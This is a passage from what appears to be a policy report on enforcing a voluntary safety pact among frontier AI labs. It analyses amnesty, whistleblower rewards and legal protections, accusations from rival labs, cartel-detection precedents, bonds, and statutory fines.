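Part of this gap exists because the policy excludes the most harmful violations. A few companies also heavily influence the figures, since three cases supplied 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. However, Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines proposed before any discount, and these too suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious. The theory predicts this pattern. A company gains little from a missing form, and an inspector can easily notice it, whereas secretly releasing a pollutant may save a lot of money and leave little trace. Labs with a similar amnesty would probably confess to late notices and miscounted computing power long before they confessed to a hidden training run.

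A regulator may learn something about a company even from its minor confessions. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records. These findings give little reason to trust a lab with a history of broken promises, particularly as regulators tended to reduce their scrutiny of firms that had come forward.

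The policy also depends on the threat of ordinary enforcement. Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that regulators have to put substantial effort into enforcement before firms take part, although other research found no link between inspections and disclosure. The threat may now be weaker, since the agency told its staff in December 2025 to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement, according to Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*. The agency also has to review the disclosures it receives, but its Inspector General concluded that it lacked the controls to screen electronic disclosures for criminal conduct or imminent hazards, as the National Law Review reports.

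### When the lab has an accomplice

Two labs might break a compute cap together, for example by pooling their chips for one forbidden run. Each could then give evidence against the other, and the two-firm game would apply to them unchanged. Feess and Walzl write in *Self-reporting in optimal law enforcement when there are criminal teams* that an authority can deter two offenders at almost no cost by making confession the better choice for each, whatever the other does. They add that this may push the offenders to agree to stay silent. Two labs working together in secret for months would have plenty of time to do so.

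A supplier is a more likely accomplice. A cloud provider might spread a large run over several accounts so no single bill looks suspicious. A chip supplier could leave a shipment out of its records, or a data contractor could prepare training material for a project it knows the pact forbids.

Suppose the supplier earns 5 from helping and faces a penalty of 40, while the lab still stands to gain 30 and lose 100. The chance of detection without a report is 0.1, and the first to report gets amnesty. If the lab is certain to keep quiet, silence is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the supplier, barely more than the 0 it would get by reporting. It should report if it thinks the lab is more than about 5% likely to do so first. The supplier shares the risk but little of the profit, so it is a much less reliable partner than another cartel member. The lab should report if it thinks the supplier is more than 29%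 likely to do so, as in the cartel.

Amnesty gives a supplier a reason to report only if the supplier would otherwise face a penalty. A cloud company that never joined the pact faces none, and it would lose a customer by reporting. Labs could agree to buy only from suppliers that accept the pact's terms and penalties, or a statute could bind suppliers directly. Kaplow and Shavell note that their reasoning also applies to private contracts, such as an employer's promise to go easier on staff who admit to theft. Amnesty would also have to protect the supplier if the lab sued it for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

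The penalty should apply only to suppliers that knew what they were helping with. A provider that rents out chips may see how much computing a customer uses without knowing what it trains. Because such a provider is innocent, permission to share its records would be more useful to it than immunity. Even a guilty supplier may hold only part of the evidence, such as bills that prove the amount of computing but not its purpose. Landeo and Spier find that some leniency for the second reporter is worthwhile when the first one's evidence might not be enough to convict. A contractor that knew the purpose could then provide the missing evidence.

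The loss of future business is harder to offset. If the lab's account were worth 25 to the supplier instead of 5, and the lab were certain to stay silent, the supplier would report only if the chance of detection exceeded 62.5%, up from 12.5%. An amnesty can't make up for losing a customer that large. The pact might have to pay the supplier or require the other labs to give it work.

The supplier's incentive to report also depends on whether the lab itself can still get amnesty. American cartel rules exclude a firm that clearly led the conspiracy, and a lab that recruits a supplier would usually be the leader. But if the pact excluded the lab from amnesty, the supplier would no longer fear that the lab might report first. In the example, the supplier would go back to comparing 1 with zero and stay silent. Keeping both eligible preserves the race, but the lab might win it and leave the supplier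 with the full penalty for a breach that mostly benefited the lab.

Labs could respond by using fewer accomplices. Landeo and Spier find that leniency discourages large groups of offenders more than small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies agreements between states, likewise says that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A lab that owns its data centres and makes its own training data can keep a secret among fewer people than one that rents data centres and outsources data production.

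### Accusations from rival labs

The other members of the pact need no amnesty and will report a breach if they can prove it, but they seldom can. A rival might hear something from a new recruit or a shared supplier, or notice that a model seems too capable for the training its maker declared. The rival usually won't have the logs needed to prove a breach.

A rival lab may also profit from a false accusation. Suppose an investigation would disrupt the accused lab enough to be worth 5 to the rival, whether or not the accused is guilty, and exposing a real breach would be worth another 20. If the rival loses nothing by accusing, it gains even when it is sure the other lab is innocent.

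The pact could require the accuser to pay a deposit, D, which it loses if investigators find nothing. If g is the chance, in the accuser's view, that the lab is guilty, and investigators always find a real breach, accusing is worthwhile when

5 + 20g − (1 − g)D > 0.

With a deposit of 10, a rival would accuse only if it thought guilt was more than about 17% likely. With a deposit of 50, it would need to be about 64% sure, so many well-founded suspicions would never reach an investigator. Honest accusers would also lose more with a large deposit when a guilty lab has hidden the evidence well.

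Confidentiality would help more. If nobody outside the investigation learned of the accusation until investigators found something, the disruption might be worth only 1 to the accuser. A deposit of 2 would then deter knowingly false accusations, but a rival that saw a 5% chance of guilt would still come forward. The pact could keep heavy penalties for a lab that invents evidence or leaves out facts that would clear the accused.

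The evidence required could increase in steps. To start an inquiry, an accuser might have to name the term broken, the approximate dates and one checkable fact, such as an invoice. This would justify a confidential request for records, and only a contradiction in those records would justify a full inspection. The accused lab could refuse to cooperate, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. They cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for treating refusal as a sign of something worse.

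Rivals may also accuse too rarely. Every compliant lab benefits when a cheat is exposed, but only the accuser pays the deposit and risks a counter-accusation. In a pact of five, each of the four compliant labs may wait for another to act.

### How cartels caught their own cheats

Cartels faced much the same problem when a member secretly undercut the agreed price. No firm would admit to a secret discount, but in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that the other members could detect one by watching where customers went, because a price cutter gains business it would not otherwise have won.

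Suppose a firm has 100 customers, each with a 0.1 probability of leaving in a normal year. It expects to lose 10, with a standard deviation of 3 if they decide independently, so losing 20 would be hard to explain as bad luck. With only 10 customers, it expects to lose 1, and losing 2 could easily be bad luck. Stigler also saw that discounts are harder to hide when a firm has to offer them to many buyers. He added that public agencies unintentionally help cartels when they open sealed bids in public, because this reveals what each firm offered.

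Stigler's method, which infers cheating from rivals' lost sales, would catch a defecting lab late. A cement maker gains from a secret discount only by selling more cement, so its rivals lose sales at once. A lab that trains a forbidden model takes no customers until it releases the model or uses it to improve a product, perhaps a year after the breach. Even then, its rivals might be losing customers because the lab had a better idea that didn't violate the pact.

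*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models a cartel that cannot tell these explanations apart. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that another firm has cheated or that demand has fallen. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then resume colluding. In the model, this threat deters all cheating, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they must still carry out the threat because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

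A safety pact could use a similar trigger, such as the release of a model far more capable than its declared training would suggest. The labs would then suspend their limits for six months. If innocent events had a 5% chance of setting off the trigger each quarter, the chance of at least one needless suspension in two years would be about 34%. A cartel's price war reduces its members' profits but helps their customers, whereas suspending a safety pact would bring back the race that the pact was meant to prevent. Labs would therefore have a strong reason to find better information than a single noisy signal.

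Real cartels did look for better information. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, draws on notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners formed in the late 1920s. Its members announced their prices openly and agreed not to depart from them in secret, but the Institute didn't set prices or output. The members also made departures easier to recognise by standardising their business practices and restricting special terms, since a refiner could hide a price cut in a discount for a large order or in generous payment for transport.

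The meetings helped the refiners interpret the rules and decide whether a suspicious sale was cheating. A refiner could explain an unusual deal before the others retaliated, which the firms in Green and Porter's model cannot do. Some members still cheated, but the others responded with limited retaliation rather than a general price war. The evidence comes from one industry with a simple product, and the notes can only cover the suspicions that members raised. Still, it suggests that regular meetings and common rules can sustain an agreement despite some cheating.

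To make this work, the refiners had to share information including their prices, terms of sale, and production and delivery figures. Labs would need to share the computing power used in each training run, counted the same way, and the results of any tests the pact requires. They would also need to explain large differences between the computing power they have and the amount they declare. Much of this would reveal their research plans to competitors, so an outside auditor would probably have to hold the detailed records and give the other labs only totals and warnings.

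## Rewards and protection for insiders who report their own lab

A lab that breaks a pact alone has no partner who might confess first, but it can't train a frontier model without staff. Engineers schedule the training run, accountants pay for the computing and safety researchers test the result. Any of these insiders could report the breach, and the lab has to weigh that risk when it decides whether to confess.

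Suppose 50 people know about the breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. As before, there is also a 10% chance that it comes to light in some other way. If all these chances are independent, the yearly chance of exposure is

1 − (0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.46.

In the earlier example, where the lab gains 30 from the breach and faces a penalty of 100, it should report once the chance of exposure exceeds 0.3. At 0.46, it expects to lose about 16 by staying silent, and a lab that knew this from the start wouldn't defect. Twenty-six informed people would be enough to raise the chance above 0.3.

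Insiders also give a lab that has already defected a reason to report itself quickly. If the pact grants amnesty only to the first to report, an earlier report from the lab's own staff would rule it out. A 46% yearly chance of an insider report is about 5% a month, so a lab that waited three months would run a 14% risk of losing its amnesty.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Colleagues hear the same news, answer to the same managers and talk to each other about whether the breach is justified. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the whole team is loyal and nobody would report, and a 20% chance that morale is so bad that each person has a 5% chance of reporting. The average chance of reporting is still 1% per person, but the yearly chance of exposure falls to about 27%, and silence becomes the better choice again.

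The lab can also limit how many people know. The chance of exposure is about 19% with ten informed people and 14% with five. A large training run needs many more workers than that, but most of them may not realise that it breaks the pact. An engineer who sees one job on one cluster can't tell whether the company's total exceeds a cap. AI agents can also do work that would otherwise have revealed the secret to more staff. This problem would be especially serious for a limit on automated AI research, since breaking it means replacing people with machines.

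In a team of ten, each person would need about a 2.5% yearly chance of reporting to bring the total back to 0.3. Rewards and legal protection are the main ways to raise each person's chance of reporting.

### Who reports, and how long it takes

Nobody has measured how likely an AI employee is to report a secret breach, so the best evidence comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reviewing interviews and press reports, and they give ranges where the record was incomplete.

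At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those were executives or mid-level employees. Nearly all of them understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing. This suggests that a lab could protect itself by letting each worker know only a small part of what it is doing, though whistleblowers who know only a small part may also be less likely to appear on a list of famous cases.

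At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases, even though only four people used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

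Beri and Baker acknowledge weaknesses in their sample. The lists contain only people whose reports succeeded, so they leave out reports that officials ignored and employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. The sample therefore can't show how likely an insider is to report, which the 50-person example depends on. Fame also distorts the figures. A named whistleblower makes a better news story, so anonymous reporting is probably more common than 13%. Retaliation may be less common than the sample suggests if it made some of the cases famous.

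The finding on motives is easier to believe, because it agrees with a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that Beri and Baker cite. Those whistleblowers could claim a share of the money the government recovered, yet they gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though people have good reason to describe their own motives favorably.

The duration of the wrongdoing is the most worrying figure for a safety pact. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, and among the 19 of these with a known end date, the median duration was about three years and a quarter lasted eight years or more. In three years, a lab could train and release several generations of models. If a breach has an even chance of staying hidden for three years, the yearly chance of exposure is only about 0.21, well below 0.3. The true chance may be even lower, because the sample excludes wrongdoing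 that never came to light.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so much of the delay must have come before they discovered it or after they first reported it. Half of them first reported inside their own organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. A pact could shorten the delay after the first report by giving insiders an outside office to approach from the start.

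### What an AI employee stands to lose

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The terms would have barred former employees from criticising OpenAI even if they relied on public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case as an example of how labs keep insiders quiet. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

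Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology; he wasn't reporting a broken law or pact. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for that freedom. His case still shows how much money an employee can stand to lose by speaking out, even before being fired. It also shows that some people will give up a large sum on principle, which is encouraging for a pact that can't pay much.

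Equity makes up a large part of pay at the frontier labs. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported data in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. An insider who owns shares loses money if the report is accurate and the company's value falls. A 20% drop would cost someone with $2 million in shares $400,000, even if the lab never retaliated.

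Foreign employees have still more to lose, because a worker whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the United States if fired. Ganz and Koch want whistleblowers to receive temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe their account. Reporting can also damage friendships. Beri and Baker describe AI as a close-knit industry, and in their sample fear of social consequences weighed on 47% to 77% of whistleblowers.

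### Rewards for reporting cartels and fraud

The US Justice Department began offering rewards for tips about cartels in July 2025. Its Antitrust Division runs the programme with the Postal Service, which already had legal power to pay informants. The National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026) reports that someone who volunteers original information can receive 15% to 30% of the money collected if the case leads to a criminal fine or similar recovery of at least $1 million. A whistleblower with a lawyer can stay anonymous at first, and a federal statute bars employers from retaliating against people who report criminal antitrust offences.

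The programme made its first award in January 2026, in a case about used-car auctions. EBLOCK, an online auction company, had bought another auction platform in 2020 and failed to stop a bid-rigging scheme there. The conspirators shared confidential bids and wrote software that placed fake ones in the names of real dealers. EBLOCK agreed to pay $3.28 million, and the whistleblower received $1 million, about 30% of it. The programme covers only offences that affect the Postal Service, but the link in this case was slight; according to Mondaq, it was enough that EBLOCK had mailed documents about the scheme.

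Omeed Assefi, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, said on the day of the award that the programme had had a "massive effect" on the supply of cases and that criminal antitrust cases without a whistleblower were becoming rare. He was praising his own programme, and a single award isn't enough to confirm his claims.

The programme's terms would suit a safety pact in some ways, because both insiders and the company would have reason to report quickly. Whistleblowers in the same case can't receive more than 30% between them, so an insider who waits for the fine to grow may have to share the reward with a colleague. Most whistleblowers complain internally before they go to the authorities, according to Mondaq, and a company that confirms the complaint can still apply for leniency. If an insider at a lab complained to a manager, the company would similarly know that its chance of amnesty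 might not last.

The Department can also reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the offence. At a lab, the engineers who ran the forbidden job would often know the most about it. Between 20% and 33% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit, so a pact that refused to pay or protect such people would lose some of its best witnesses.

Whistleblowers may have to wait years for their money, since most programmes pay only after the case and any appeals have ended. On 20 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that pays whistleblowers $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip about health care fraud or government benefit fraud leads to criminal charges. They can still qualify for a larger reward later. A pact could copy this by making a first payment when investigators confirm the main facts. But the sum would have to be much larger, because an engineer on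 $557,000 a year earns $30,000 in about three weeks.

A percentage of a small fine wouldn't be enough either. To replace Kokotajlo's $2 million, a 30% reward would require a fine of about $6.7 million, and a 15% reward would require $13.3 million. If the insider had only a one-in-five chance of being paid, as they saw it, the fines would have to be five times as large for them to break even on average. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than existing programmes do, unless the penalties are very large. They also say the reward must be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. A voluntary pact has no fines to share, so its members would have to set aside money for rewards in advance.

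Rewards need not be open to everyone. An embedded evaluator, for example, already has a duty to look for breaches, and Beri and Baker note that full rewards may be excessive for auditors and others with such a duty.

### Objections to paying whistleblowers

Rewards may attract false reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for tips about financial misconduct, received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say its team of 30 to 50 staff is too small for the work. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to penalties. If regulators penalise innocent firms often enough, firms gain little by obeying the rules.

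The running example shows how much error a pact could tolerate. With a 46% chance of exposure, a lab expects to lose about 16 by defecting. If false reports gave a compliant lab a 5% chance of the same penalty of 100, it would expect to lose only 5, so complying would still be better. Defecting would become the better choice only if the chance of a wrongful penalty rose above about 16%. A five-member pact should be able to stay well below that, provided it has technical staff to check claims before anyone is punished.

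It is harder to say whether money drives out moral motives. An employee who would have spoken up on principle may hesitate if colleagues will assume the motive was money. Suppose that ten of the 50 insiders would report on principle, each with a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, and that the other 40 would never report without a reward. The chance of exposure is still about 46%. If a reward halves the chance that each of the ten reports and gives each of the others a 1% chance, exposure rises to about 53%. But if it gives each of the others only a 0.25% chance, exposure falls to about 37%, which is lower than with no reward.

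Beri and Baker cite a review that finds conflicting experimental results on whether this happens, but also finds that rewards make people more likely to report. They conclude that the benefits probably outweigh the costs. That seems reasonable for large rewards, but less so for small ones, which could offend principled people without tempting anyone else. The pact could also let whistleblowers refuse the money or give it away.

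### What the law protects now

Protection against retaliation is cheaper than a reward, and it helps people whatever their motives. No general US federal law protects private employees who report their employer. Congress has passed separate statutes for railways, food companies and other industries, but none for AI. The most important protection for employees of the frontier labs is therefore a section of the California Labor Code. LawAI explains that it covers employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. It doesn't cover someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

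California tried to fill this gap in 2025 with SB 53, a law on frontier AI. It applies to developers of models above a high technical threshold and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. But it protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only when they come from staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The risk must also be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

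Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and all employees, but legislators narrowed the definition within a few days in September, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025). Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, the Public Press reports. LawAI finds the definition of a covered employee ambiguous, so an engineer who schedules training runs might not qualify either. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, which leaves employees unsure what they could win in court. SB 53 might not last in its present form, because the FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to Representative Trahan's office (cited by Saxena).

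The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law, requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch think the main reason people don't report is the belief that nothing will happen, so they consider such deadlines essential. Three months may be too slow for an AI pact, since a lab with a large cluster could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

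The main proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced that May with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security failures that might allow the theft of advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay and damages, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

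The bill offers no rewards, and it doesn't mention lost equity. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let whistleblowers recover equity, but they want this written into the law. They also want explicit protection for safety researchers who raise concerns as part of their normal work, since a lab could otherwise argue that they were only doing their jobs.

Retaliation is often hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two were unrelated, and Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in her position can prove otherwise. Ganz and Koch propose presuming retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. After that, the employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would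 have acted the same way anyway.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill's provisions on chip exports in November. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes, the proposal will lapse in January with the other pending bills.

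### Whether the breach of a pact would count

In the earlier example, a lab secretly exceeds its compute cap by 30%. An engineer who reports this in California has no obvious protection under the Labor Code, because breaking a voluntary promise to competitors doesn't in itself violate the law. The EU directive raises the same difficulty.

The engineer might do better to report that the lab lied about complying with the pact. If the lab made that claim to customers or investors, the false statement could be illegal even though the training run wasn't. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. But an engineer who knows how much computing a run used may not know what the company told its investors.

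SB 53 offers another route because it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must address, among other things, industry-consensus best practices and the safeguards a lab considers before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025). If a lab wrote the pact's limits into its framework and then secretly ignored them, an employee could argue that it had violated SB 53. Any employee can report such a violation, so the narrow definition of covered staff wouldn't matter. Labs that wanted to make a pact credible could do this without new legislation.

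Under the federal bill, the engineer's protection would depend on which term the lab broke. A lab that kept training a model after it had failed a test for dangerous hacking abilities would arguably be failing to respond to a specific danger. Exceeding a compute cap by 30% is a weaker case, because the extra computing might produce nothing dangerous. The engineer could say that the labs had set the cap to prevent a danger, but a court might ask what this particular model could do. The reasonable-belief standard would help, but few people would want to risk their careers on how a judge might apply it.

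Protection also depends on who receives the report. The bill covers disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people inside the company, but it would not cover disclosures to an office that the labs set up to run their pact. Trade secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016, it has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sent training logs to a private pact office could be sued even if the logs proved a breach of the pact.

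The labs could solve much of this by contract. Each could promise not to punish anyone who reports a suspected breach to the pact office, and could exempt such reports from its confidentiality agreements. Employees would need a right to enforce these promises themselves, because the other labs might have little interest in suing over one person's job. The exemption should cover only confidential reports to that office. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies get competitors' secrets by hiring their staff, and public disclosure could also spread dangerous information. A government could also make it illegal to secretly breach a registered pact, so that existing whistleblower laws would apply.

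### Insiders in states that watch them

A pact that included labs in several countries would need reports from people who risk much more than their jobs. If a government supports the breach, the authorities an employee would normally turn to are on the lab's side, and they may monitor the employee's messages and travel. Suppose this cuts each person's yearly chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%. With 50 informed people, the chance of exposure would be about 14%, only slightly above the 10% from other sources alone. It would take about 500 informed people to bring it back to 45%.

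Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas, which allow foreign informants to live in the United States, to whistleblowers abroad who report violations such as chip smuggling. They note that possible witnesses are all over the world, including at the factories in Taiwan that make advanced chips. They also recommend witness protection for people who face threats of violence.

A visa or a promise of asylum mainly helps people who are already able to leave. It would do little for an engineer whose passport the state controls, and the state could punish relatives who stay behind. An offer would therefore have to include the family, and the engineer would need to know its terms before taking any risk. The engineer would also need a safe way to make contact, perhaps during a conference abroad, and might bring no documents from the lab, because carrying them out would be the most dangerous part. Investigators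 could still use the engineer's account to decide which data centre to ask about.

If a rival government offers the whistleblower asylum, the accused state could dismiss the evidence by claiming that its rival had bought it, and might see the offer as an attempt to recruit its scientists. Even a state that was complying might then restrict its researchers' travel and foreign contacts, which would make it harder for the other members to learn what it was doing. An international office that accepted reports about every member on the same terms would be easier to trust, but it would still need a country willing to take the whistleblower in.

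## Penalties behind a pact, and antitrust law against it

Amnesty is worth only as much to a lab as the penalty it expects to avoid. If a lab faces a $1 million fine for a secret training run, and there is a 46% chance that someone exposes the run, amnesty saves the lab $460,000 on average. No lab would give up a model worth billions for that. Insiders and suppliers may make discovery likely, but the pact also needs a penalty large enough to deter labs.

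### How large the penalty must be

A lab that cares only about money will comply if

pF > G,

where p is the chance that someone discovers the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain from defecting. Suppose a lab would earn an extra $5 billion by secretly exceeding a compute cap and releasing a better model than its rivals can. In the earlier example with 50 informed insiders, p was 46%, so the penalty would have to exceed about $11 billion. Without the insiders, p was 10%, and the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion.

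The pact could also take back the gain, for example by making the lab delete the model before earning anything from it. The lab would then keep the $5 billion only if nobody found out, and the additional penalty would have to exceed G(1 − p)/p. The middle row below uses the 27% chance from the example in which the whole team tends to be either loyal or disloyal.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if the lab keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain |
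|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| 27% | $18.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 46% | $10.9 billion | $5.9 billion |

Taking back the lab's gain from a breach nearly halves the penalty needed when the chance of being caught is 46%. At 10%, it makes little difference, because the lab usually isn't caught and so keeps the gain.

Discovery also has to lead to a penalty. If half of exposed breaches end in a weak settlement or no finding, a 46% chance of discovery means only a 23% chance of punishment, and the penalty has to be about $22 billion.

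The gain is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Anthropic's planned public offering could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If a secret lead raised the value of a company that size by 2%, the gain would be $28 billion, and at 46% the penalty would have to exceed $60 billion. A lab might also keep to the pact for reasons the formula leaves out, such as the risk that its best researchers would resign.

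### Penalties the labs could agree among themselves

Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to their shareholders, which is one reason they fear criminal cartel law. Members of a private pact can threaten each other only with the loss of money or something else they value.

The simplest method is a contract that requires a defector to pay damages to the other labs. A court, or an arbitrator chosen by the labs, would decide whether a breach had occurred. However, ordinary damages cover only the victims' losses and aren't raised to account for breaches that nobody discovers. If the four compliant labs could prove $2 billion in lost sales, a defector with a 46% chance of exposure would expect to pay about $0.9 billion, far less than it gained. The public, which bears the danger, would receive nothing. The contract could instead set damages at $11 billion, but American courts usually refuse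 to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the likely loss.

A bond removes the problem of collecting the money. Each lab would deposit $11 billion with an independent agent, who would pay it out if a panel of technical and legal experts found a breach. Even a lab that complied would lose $440 million a year if it could earn 4 percentage points more by investing the money itself. A $50 billion bond would cost it $2 billion a year, so if detection is weak, it would be better to spend money on finding breaches than to require larger deposits. Holland & Knight lists fiduciary duties among the legal risks of pacing agreements, and shareholders might well ask why directors had deposited billions to secure a promise to slow down.

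The panel might also hesitate to take $11 billion on incomplete evidence. A schedule of penalties would help, with perhaps $500 million for missing records, $3 billion for an undeclared run and the whole bond for continuing after a failed safety test. But the smaller penalties would have to be for breaches that bring smaller gains, or a lab could find it worthwhile to break the rules and pay. The pact would have to keep the bond for a year or two after a member left. Otherwise a lab could train a forbidden model in secret, withdraw, collect its bond and release the model.

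If the four other labs shared a forfeited bond, each would gain $2.75 billion from a finding of guilt, which would give them a strong reason to accuse a rival on weak evidence. Paying the bond into a fund for safety research would avoid this. A compliant lab would still risk a wrongful finding, and if the chance of one were 2% a year, its expected loss would be $220 million a year.

The labs could also share something valuable, and the other members could decide to cut off any lab that cheated. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint safety tests, incident reports and pooled computing power among the forms that cooperation could take. If access were worth $500 million a year and expulsion lasted three years, a 46% chance of expulsion would give an expected cost of about $0.7 billion. The leading lab would probably have the least to lose, since it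 needs the others' help least, and the others would lose whatever it had contributed. Rivals that jointly cut off a competitor may also face an antitrust claim.

A surety bond could make the $11 billion penalty cheaper to guarantee and still deter defection, because the insurer would guarantee the payment and then recover it from the lab. An ordinary insurance policy that paid the penalty would remove the deterrent, and California law doesn't let insurers cover losses that a company causes wilfully. At 1% a year, the bond would cost $110 million instead of $440 million. The panel would still decide whether there had been a breach, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the lab before signing. However, few insurers could guarantee $11 billion for one lab, let alone five, and an insurer that doubted it could recover the money would ask for collateral, which would bring back much of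 the cost.

Finally, the pact could use part of each penalty to reward the insiders who exposed the breach, with the pact's office judging their claims. Even 1% of an $11 billion penalty is $110 million, far more than most engineers stand to lose. If rewards raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 46%, they would also cut the necessary penalty by $39 billion. But the reward fund would be empty until the first case succeeded, and insiders might not trust a promise to pay. Interest on the cash bonds could fill it sooner. At 3%, a single $11 billion deposit would earn $330 million a year.

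### Fines in AI statutes

A statute can turn a promise to rivals into a duty owed to the state. A public official then decides whether to enforce that duty, and a lab can't escape it by leaving the pact. But the main laws on frontier AI don't cap compute, so a lab that exceeded an agreed cap would owe a fine only if it also broke one of the rules below.

| Law | Who enforces it | Main triggers | Maximum fine |
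|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general, through the courts | Failing to publish required documents or report an incident; breaking the lab's own safety framework; lying about compliance with it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general, through the courts | Failures such as missing a required report or making a false statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
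| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breaking the duties on general-purpose models, such as reducing systemic risks; refusing information or access; giving misleading answers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalty triggers would suit a pact whose members wrote its cap into their published frameworks. But the attorney general would have to prove about 11,000 separate violations to reach $11 billion in penalties. New York's fines are also too small to matter to a lab that stands to gain $5 billion.

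The European fine is large enough to matter to a lab. One with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, although the maximum would reach $11 billion only if turnover exceeded $360 billion. The conditions that trigger the fine fit a pact less well, because exceeding a private cap doesn't in itself break the Act. A lab would be more likely to be fined if the Commission asked how a model had been trained and the lab left the secret run out of its answer.

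Federal proposals are no closer to the required amount. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day, a lab would have to defy an emergency order for about 18 months to owe $11 billion, and the government would first have to know enough to issue the order. Senate negotiators discussed a different approach in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. A pact might influence what counts as reasonable, since a lab that ignored a limit it had agreed to would have trouble defending itself.

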